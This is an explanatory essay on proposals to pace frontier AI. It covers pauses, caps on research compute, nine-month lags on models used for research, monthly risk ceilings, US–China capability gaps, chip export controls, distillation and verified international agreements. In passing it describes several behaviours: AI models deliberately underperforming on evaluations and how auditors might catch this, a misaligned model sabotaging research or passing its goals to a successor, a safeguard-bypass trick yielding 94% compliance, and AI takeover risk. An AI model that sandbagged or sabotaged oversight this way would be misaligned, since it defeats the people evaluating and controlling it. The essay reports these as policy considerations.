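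Catch-up isn't inevitable, however. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that it happens only if a limit ends suddenly (or companies evade it) and progress can then largely return to its old path. A government can prevent the first condition. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late has four times the compute it would have had on time. If it may use only an eighth of this for capability research, instead of the usual half, it follows the original path exactly 12 months behind. A government that wants the full year of delay therefore has to keep limiting research after the pause ends.

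### Six weeks at Anthropic

Under Gan's equation, a six-week halt to all capability research at the start of the takeoff delays the takeoff's end by about 15 days. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lifland reports that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model.

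The main reason for the difference is that Anthropic delayed one stage of training and continued the rest of its research. Its staff and models can still look for better methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models through post-training. When the big run begins, it can use what they found. Hammond thinks the newest abilities come mostly from longer post-training on older clusters of chips. If so, a delay to pre-training leaves much of what drives progress unaffected. The two estimates also assume different dates and use different models, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure of how much research continued. Lifland suspects the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

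Outsiders can't easily tell how long the delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. The article takes this as a sign that the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

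### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's second option would let companies continue research to make models more capable, but with little compute. For example, they would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

Auditors inside the companies would check how the companies used their chips, and protections for whistleblowers would help. Companies could still try to evade both minimums. For example, a friendly outside firm could pose as a customer, use an AI company's models to produce training data and sell the data back to that company. The group would therefore ban AI companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

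Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable and the companies understand it better than any regulator could. The group proposes making companies publish it, so that a company that used its safety compute for capability research would be funding work that every competitor could use. But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which makes them less relevant to the models that matter. The group suggests starting with a safety-compute minimum of about 5%, low enough to do no harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it once the publication rules work.

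The group assumes that the safety research helps capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. In Gan's model, companies normally spend half their compute on capability research, so their effective research budget would fall to a fifth of its normal size. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so it would fall to about 45% of normal, and the takeoff would take 28 months instead of 18. If none of the safety work helped capabilities, it would take 33 months. ChinaTalk similarly observes that a company can give up a large share of its chips and lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute.

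Nearly all of those extra ten months come early. Companies reach the halfway point more than nine months late. By then they have bought so many more chips that the second half takes 3.7 months, less than a month longer than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project considers this the main weakness of fixed shares. It would rather gain time late in the takeoff, when the risk is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

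In November, two members of the group revised the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes a single cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their example of a company without the cap, capability research gets 64% of compute and customers get 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research accelerates because AI does it. In Gan's model, the same cap adds about seven months if it begins with the takeoff. Larsen and Dean's cap would probably start earlier, which may explain some of the difference. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

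A cap like this depends on accurate records of compute use. On the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which each company logs every job, the chip-hours it used and the model involved, for an independent auditor to check. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat once companies have a strong reason to, but that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of a company's compute, hidden research could still exceed the 5% that the August proposal allowed. A cap of 15% would be easier to enforce but would gain less time.

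### Older models for AI research

The third option restricts the AI that does the research, not the compute. For research, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models immediately, so the public might get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. At present, companies often use their best models internally first.

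The AI Futures Project also likes this rule because a lag delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule matters most if AI speeds up research dramatically. People who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to be only a small burden.

Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research, which is harder than checking the model's age because much of AI research is ordinary programming. Exemptions for safety research or testing would bring back the problem of telling exempt work from restricted work. The group thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

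In Gan's model, a nine-month lag delays the end of the takeoff by about seven months. This assumes that companies may use the AI model that started the takeoff for the first nine months. If they had to use older AI models from the beginning, the delay would be longer.

| Rule, starting with the takeoff unless stated | Takeoff lasts | Delay | Time to cover the second half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
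| None | 18.0 months | None | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause | 23.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | 28.6 months | 10.6 months | 13.5 months, including the pause |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | 28.2 months | 10.2 months | 3.7 months |
| Nine-month lag on models used for research | 25.3 months | 7.3 months | 6.1 months |

The lag produces less total delay than the minimum shares but doubles the time companies take to complete the second half. Early in the takeoff, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good at research as the latest one. Later it is far worse, so the rule slows research more as AI improves. The ordering of the rules is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the model is not precise enough to justify the decimals and Gan's scale of capability has no natural unit.

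In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Caps on research compute slow progress immediately, while deployment lags bring more of their benefit later. They rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, but otherwise they would push for whichever is easier to enact.

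### Waits of 14 to 90 days

The 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law is much shorter, though a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which exempts alignment, security and other safety work.

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These delays are roughly a quarter of those he expects from the longer wait. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges.

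A waiting period can delay AI by more than its own length, while a pause usually delays it by less. A company pauses once and then starts to catch up, but a waiting period applies to every new model, so each one starts contributing to the next one later, and the delays add up. Gan's model matches Lifland's on this point, with a constant 14-day lag delaying the end of the takeoff by about three and a half weeks. If Anthropic's two-week rule lasts, it could therefore matter more than the company's six-week delay, which received most of the headlines.

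The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated a longer delay of 84 days and was still appalled. He supposed that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, with a 14-day wait for each. His estimate is generous because it assumes that nothing improves during a wait. In practice researchers keep working with the previous model, which is why the forecasting model gives only about a third as much delay. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

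A waiting period could also produce less delay than these estimates. Lifland's figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the agency compared each model with an older one. Tech Trenches adds that under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company decides what counts as capability research, which has to wait, and what counts as safety research, which doesn't. This is a real weakness, though evaluators working inside the company could reduce it.

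Lifland calls a wait of 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants longer waits. The August proposal's wait is nine months, which is three to four and a half times as long as 60 to 90 days.

### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option is to regulate the danger directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's hazard, the chance per month that it causes an existential catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The government would combine their estimates and require every company to keep its hazard below a limit, such as 1% a month.

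The delay from such a rule would come late, when models are most dangerous. The rule would also reward precautions that speed limits do not, such as switching to a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor. A company with strong evidence that its models were safe could go faster.

The group derived the 1% figure from a worked example. It supposed that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a well-run system of this kind could reduce it to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spread across three companies, that 40% risk comes to roughly 1% a month each. The group acknowledges that this is lax. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

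A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer the takeoff lasts. If three companies each used their full 1% every month, the chance of catastrophe would be 40% after 17 months and 59% after 30. Presumably they would use less in the early months, but to limit total risk, a government would still have to lower the monthly limit as the takeoff got longer.

Nobody can say in advance how much delay such a cap on risk would cause, because that depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan explains that rules on compute, by contrast, fix the delay but leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model would start out about 57 times as hazardous as a cap of close to 1% a month allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company puts all its compute into safety research, so the company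 would need at least 17 months before it could run the model legally. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need almost three years.

This depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgments against a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because the estimates are partly subjective. Bribery over compute shares would be easier to catch because the accounts can be checked for discrepancies. The assessors might also reward companies for looking safe in the short term and neglect research that takes longer to produce results.

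In August the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal rule, if a government could prepare for it properly and run it well. Mowshowitz found it the most interesting of the four. By December, Lifland argued that caps on research compute were better for now. Amodei prefers to let the government block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with a model's capabilities. That decision would depend on much the same judgments about risk. Lifland accepts that governments should have this power, despite what he calls "many huge problems".

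### Measuring capability

A government that wants to tighten or loosen any of these rules as AI improves needs a way to measure how capable it has become. OpenAI published a record of its base models' perplexity and suggested it as a measure that could help with pacing, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. A base model is what pre-training produces. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its perplexity is

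exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is continuous, takes little compute, and can be compared over time if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way.

But a base model's perplexity doesn't reflect post-training, which can make the model much better at programming or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. If Hammond is right that the newest abilities come mostly from post-training, a cap on perplexity would have the same weakness as Anthropic's six-week delay, because it would slow pre-training but leave the rest of research free to continue.

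The AI Futures Project had suggested a broader measure in August, such as Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, with some tests kept private so that companies could not train for them. A company could still train its models to do badly on purpose. To catch this, evaluators could briefly train a model on AI research tasks and see whether its score jumped. They could also use AI auditors to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained models to do badly. Both checks require access to a company's unreleased models, which existing laws don't give to outside evaluators.

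## How long one country can slow down alone

The rules described so far bind only the companies of the country that adopts them. If the United States restrains its companies and China doesn't, Chinese companies can keep going and may take the lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for this reason. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

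Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that if China leads in AI, the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced systems to replace the many human enforcers that repression still requires. The Party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. The first country to have a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws on its own, could also use it to break into other countries' infrastructure. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in holding them back.

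### How far behind China is

Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements, based on its index of many benchmarks. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14.

Most other estimates are close to this. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the US standards institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives a wider range in PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, saying that a Chinese company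 matches the best new American model after six to 18 months.

Some reports make the gap look much smaller because they compare scores, not dates. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A small difference in scores can still take many months to close, especially near the top of a test, where scores bunch together. On another index in November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a difference of 28%.

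It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might be growing to nine months. The size of the gap also depends on the skill measured. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind, while Epoch AI's general index put such models only four months behind in the first part of the year.

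All these comparisons use released models. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, and Chinese companies seem to release theirs sooner, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap matters less than what would happen to it if the United States slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and the rest comes from diffusion, meaning gains from the leader's published, copied or stolen methods and models. If the leader stops, China soon has less left to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is only four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

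Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* turns this into a model. In its simplest version, the follower moves at a speed of

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the remaining gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose that the follower has kept pace six months behind the leader, with 80% of its progress coming from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower starts at its old speed. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion contributes half as much, so the follower moves at 60% of its old speed. Just before it draws level, only its own research is left and it moves at 20%. From an initial gap *G*₀, catching up takes

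ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) / *δ*

months. In this example the answer is about 12, twice the original lead. Gan's full model, with growing compute and AI that speeds up research, also gives 12 months, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion.

This doesn't confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate, because Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the group and calculated the diffusion they imply. The 81% was not measured, and in the simple version it would be 94% for a four-month lead with the same catch-up time, or 58% for an eight-month lead. Other inputs are also assumptions, including the 18-month takeoff and the square-root rule for research compute.

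The follower in Gan's main scenario also does very slow research on its own. At equal capability, it runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its own compute. Chinese companies would catch up sooner if their own research contributed more. These results are for a follower that starts six months behind.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
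|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

A country that is six months behind the leader but has the same compute can reach the leader's current level in less than six months, because it now has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

Estimates of China's disadvantage in compute are much smaller than the one in Gan's main scenario. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one between the two countries, but at about 3.5 to one between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have a 16-to-one advantage. If Chinese researchers use their chips as productively as Americans do, a 16-to-one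 disadvantage means that their own research runs at a quarter of the American speed. According to the table, they would then catch up in nine to ten months, or in about seven if the disadvantage were 3.5 to one. China would therefore probably catch up within about a year of a complete American halt.

IFP's work supports the idea that diffusion matters a great deal. IFP estimates that the difference in compute alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. The 13-month figure is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of one year, but it measures how far behind China would be if it had never distilled American models. The evidence that distillation closes half the gap is thin, and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

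A country can slow down for much longer than it can stop. In the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion stops helping the follower once the two are level. In practice, this means the leader has to spend about as much compute on capability research as the follower does. In Gan's main scenario, that is less than 1% of the leader's compute. If the follower puts half its chips into research, as the leader does at full speed, the leader would need about 3% with a 16-to-one chip advantage and 14% with a 3.5-to-one advantage. With the smaller advantage, American companies could eventually lose the lead under a rule that left them only 5% of their compute for capability research.

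Slowing down also uses up lead time that the country might need later, even if it stays ahead throughout. In Gan's main scenario, when a leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the time the follower would need to catch up after a halt falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5 months.

### Rules that protect the leader and endanger the world

A rule can make the leading country's AI safer and still raise the total risk. Gan compares several domestic rules, assuming the follower keeps racing. The probabilities below start from the AI Futures Project's assumed 75% risk for a full-speed takeoff, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values.

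| What the leader does | Global chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower's AI | Global chance if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
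| Pauses for 12 months and serves only customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

Without the follower, the risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when its AI is most capable. The follower catches up at that point, so for some time two countries instead of one are running highly dangerous AI. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so much of it comes while the follower's AI is still too weak to do much damage.

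This complicates the position of the AI Futures Project, which would rather gain time late in the takeoff and considers a risk ceiling the ideal rule. The group acknowledges that gaining time at lower capability levels might be better if companies are bad at preventing theft and copying, because rivals would have less to take from weaker models.

The finding depends heavily on how the race ends. The first two columns of probabilities assume that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's program. If both takeoffs run to completion, the ceiling makes no difference and the rule on older models helps slightly. Slowing down alone then achieves little under any of these rules unless the follower also becomes more careful. With a 12-month pause for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about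 safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower program but adopts half of what the leader learns. A leader that slows down alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research with its rival.

### Chips

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing the rival's own research, as export controls aim to do, or by tightening security so that the rival has less to copy. In Gan's model, cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to almost 15. These results don't show that security is a better investment than export controls, because the two cuts differ in size and the model leaves out their cost. In the simple version with a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is actually nine months,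 a 10% cut in the rival's own research still adds 0.6 months, but the same cut in diffusion adds only 0.3.

To slow China's AI research, the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, March 2024) forecast that perfectly effective controls would raise the cost of training roughly tenfold by 2027 for a country with older chips, and that such a country would be two to three years behind the frontier. China is actually well under a year behind, which suggests that the controls leak or that Chinese companies have found other ways to keep up.

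Export controls on chips probably leak a good deal. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the law allowed because it covered the sale of chips but not their rental. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

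The US government also loosened the rules itself, letting Nvidia sell China a weaker chip from July 2025 and its second most powerful chips from January 2026, according to PolitiFact. Beijing has avoided buying these chips so that its own industry can develop, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Washington is wary of harsher measures because China could respond by cutting off the rare earths that American missile and drone makers need.

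There is also good evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and executives at leading Chinese companies name the lack of chips as a main constraint. Tom's Hardware reports that after the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips this autumn, data centres in the region had spare capacity and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases. It should be clearer in a few months whether closing the rental loophole widens the gap.

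China's other strengths don't seem to make up for this. Qian points out that its greater supply of electricity is no use for AI without chips to power. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Even if scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods, as some people think, testing them takes compute too, and American companies can adopt whatever the Chinese publish.

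Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States can control in the race. Anthropic believes closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If a country can slow down only by as much as it leads, this would allow considerably more delay. But the people Qian asked in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and Qian suspects that fear of China would keep raising the number.

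### Copying and theft

Distillation happens on a large scale. ChinaTalk reports that in one campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in September, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

American companies have recently made their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90 to 99% less data. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

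These defences have limits. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Most importantly, a programming agent's actions have to remain visible to the customer, because the agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. Chinese companies can train on those actions and the finished code. This gap is serious because programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

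Gan models diffusion as a steady process that closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, could close most of it overnight, because the thief would not need to imitate the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason. Citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, he warns that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state and would probably need help.

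If American companies' security stays this weak, racing also helps China, which might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company builds it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the stage where it matters most. This is the best answer to the claim that restraint gives China the lead, but it requires companies to use the time to improve security. Slowing down alone would leave less to steal but wouldn't make theft any harder.

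Slowing down may also shrink a country's lead less than expected, because racing causes setbacks too. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and thinks a steadier pace might avoid some of these losses. And when American companies hold back new models, their rivals have to wait longer for models to copy. If copying gives China six months of progress, ChinaTalk argues, a six-month delay in American releases could leave the gap about the same.

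### What China has said and done

China's government dismissed Amodei's plan as Cold War thinking, and the plan gave it little reason to react differently. Amodei proposed eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but in the same essay he urged Washington to withhold chips from China and keep America's lead as large as possible. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in AI, from chips to models, and a national programme called AI+ promotes the use of AI across the economy and the state.

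Chinese companies also appear to take fewer precautions than American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Zhipu's reported delay this autumn was due to a lack of chips, not caution.

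A few signs suggest that China might slow down too. Anthropic says that more researchers and policy experts in China now worry about the dangers of AI, and the American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on the subject in 2024. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to develop safely. China's conduct during a race is weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown, since its companies currently have strong reasons to hurry.

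If China didn't follow, the group says, the United States could speed up again before it lost the lead. To do this in time, American officials would have to know how capable China's unreleased models were, and they couldn't learn that from public benchmarks.

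## International agreements and how long they could hold

An agreement could let American and Chinese officials inspect each other's data centres, giving them access that public benchmarks can't, so neither country would have to slow down on trust alone. Both sides would declare their AI chips, inspectors would check the declarations, and monitoring equipment would track how the chips were used. If one side broke the rules, the other would have to respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* borrows this approach from nuclear arms control. American officials who assessed the START treaty in 1989 separated three problems: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

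### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes such an agreement in detail. The group calls the plan the least bad one it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving under supervision until 2035, when it reaches about the level of top human experts. Both countries then pause until 2040. According to Axios, the group calls this a "verified slowdown".

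The two governments start with the chips. The few companies that can design advanced AI chips and the few factories that can make them are all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Inspectors at the factories can therefore follow new chips to licensed buyers. To find existing chips, the governments check sales records and look for buildings that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed sites that the other country may audit.

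A ceiling limits how capable AI may become, and the two countries raise it together. Each country, rather than a world regulator, regulates its own companies and lets the others see what those companies are doing. Other countries follow the same rules in exchange for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The plan also requires companies to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, gives the reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. If auditors came once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits. It could also disguise dangerous work as alignment research, and a few government auditors might not have the expertise to notice. Logs from research data centres would therefore go online as the work happens, so that rival companies and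 foreign governments can check them for problems. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Open research also helps anyone running a secret project. The paper accepts this drawback partly because it favors letting other companies and countries catch up. It considers a world with many similar AI systems safer than one in which a few companies or governments control the best.

### What inspectors could check

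The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it. Some checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), as soon as inspectors were allowed into data centres, they could start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

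Besides counting chips, inspectors have to tell whether a data centre is running existing models for customers or training new ones. The equipment for this isn't ready. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, thinks finishing it would take one to two years. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Both estimates come from people who favour the plan, and no rival governments have tried such a system on each other.

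*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two further difficulties. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets. It is also much harder for a government to prove that it has no undeclared data centres than to show that its declared ones follow the rules. Publishing all research would reduce the problem of secrecy for AI companies, but a military would still have secrets to protect.

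The plan tries to solve the second problem by keeping hidden projects too small to matter. According to the plan's calculations, a government with the missing 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The square-root rule in Gan's model gives a similar figure. A hidden project that used all of those chips for research would work at about 17% of the speed of a national programme that uses half its chips for research. If the hidden stock never grew, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed would take about 15 years. Copying from the open projects would shorten that time.

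Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies, with their enormous data centres, to get there in months. If AI research depends so little on compute, the world without an agreement is even more dangerous than it looks.

### The threat to destroy data centres

The compute overhang that builds up in the licensed sites is a bigger problem than the hidden chips. In Kokotajlo's example, a company that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal broke down in 2033.

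His team's answer is to let each country destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. One way is to design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Another is for each country to build its new data centres within the rival's reach but away from its own cities. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the rival's sites without firing missiles at the rival's territory. His team suggests using both methods.

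Kokotajlo argues that destroying a data centre has to be expensive for the country that does it, or governments would threaten it over tariffs. But the expense also makes the threat harder to believe. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Unlike a country that launches nuclear weapons, which expects the other side to launch its own, a country that breaks an AI agreement might expect the other side to do nothing, because retaliation would deprive both economies of their compute.

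The scenario's forecasts strengthen this objection, because they make the threat least believable in the years when the pause depends on it. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work and most people live on a dividend from the AI economy. A president who destroyed China's new data centres could expect to lose America's, and with them much of that income.

Kokotajlo accepts that the agreement could fail. He imagines that alignment research has made real progress and a new American president is enthusiastic about AI. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but don't dare wreck the world economy over a danger that may not exist, so the companies go ahead. He still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to examine the evidence.

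Davidson would rather forbid new data centres and let methods improve. If such a deal broke down, countries would have no large stock of unused chips and would need years to build one. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he objects that nobody can uninvent a better method, and that new methods are more likely than extra chips to break existing safety techniques. He adds that extra compute could make safer designs practical. If a model that people can understand takes ten times as much compute to run, a country whose supply is growing quickly will have enough within a year or two.

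### The authors' doubts and the critics' objections

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, objected to the scenario's focus on a race with China. Kokotajlo now regrets that focus because he thinks it gives too much ground to the idea that America can't regulate AI until China does.

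Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to take it seriously, collects other objections, several of them political, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada makes a soft target. Two others argue that China won't accept permanent second place and that America will insist on staying first. Alexander expects China to welcome a deal because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. China could both reject permanent second place and welcome a tie, in which case the hard part would be persuading America to give up its lead.

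Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until a crisis makes them attractive, and compares them with the lockdowns and cash payments of the Covid pandemic. This is true of some agreements, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a government that believed superintelligence was near, and as dangerous as the project says, might simply take over the AI companies.

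Ramez Naam, another critic in Mowshowitz's collection, calls the plan a well-intentioned recipe for authoritarianism because it controls what people may do with computers and research. Alexander replies to similar complaints in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he recalls a Washington insider's frustration with technologists who insisted that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. The plan tries to limit how much power anyone gains by leaving regulation to each country and opening research to the public. But it requires governments to know where almost every advanced chip is and what it is doing, and future governments could misuse that knowledge.

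Much of this disagreement depends on whether superintelligence is coming. Naam says that evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control would change his mind. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that the two camps should agree now on which events would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could sign because they don't expect such events. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since the AI world has already passed several supposed red lines.

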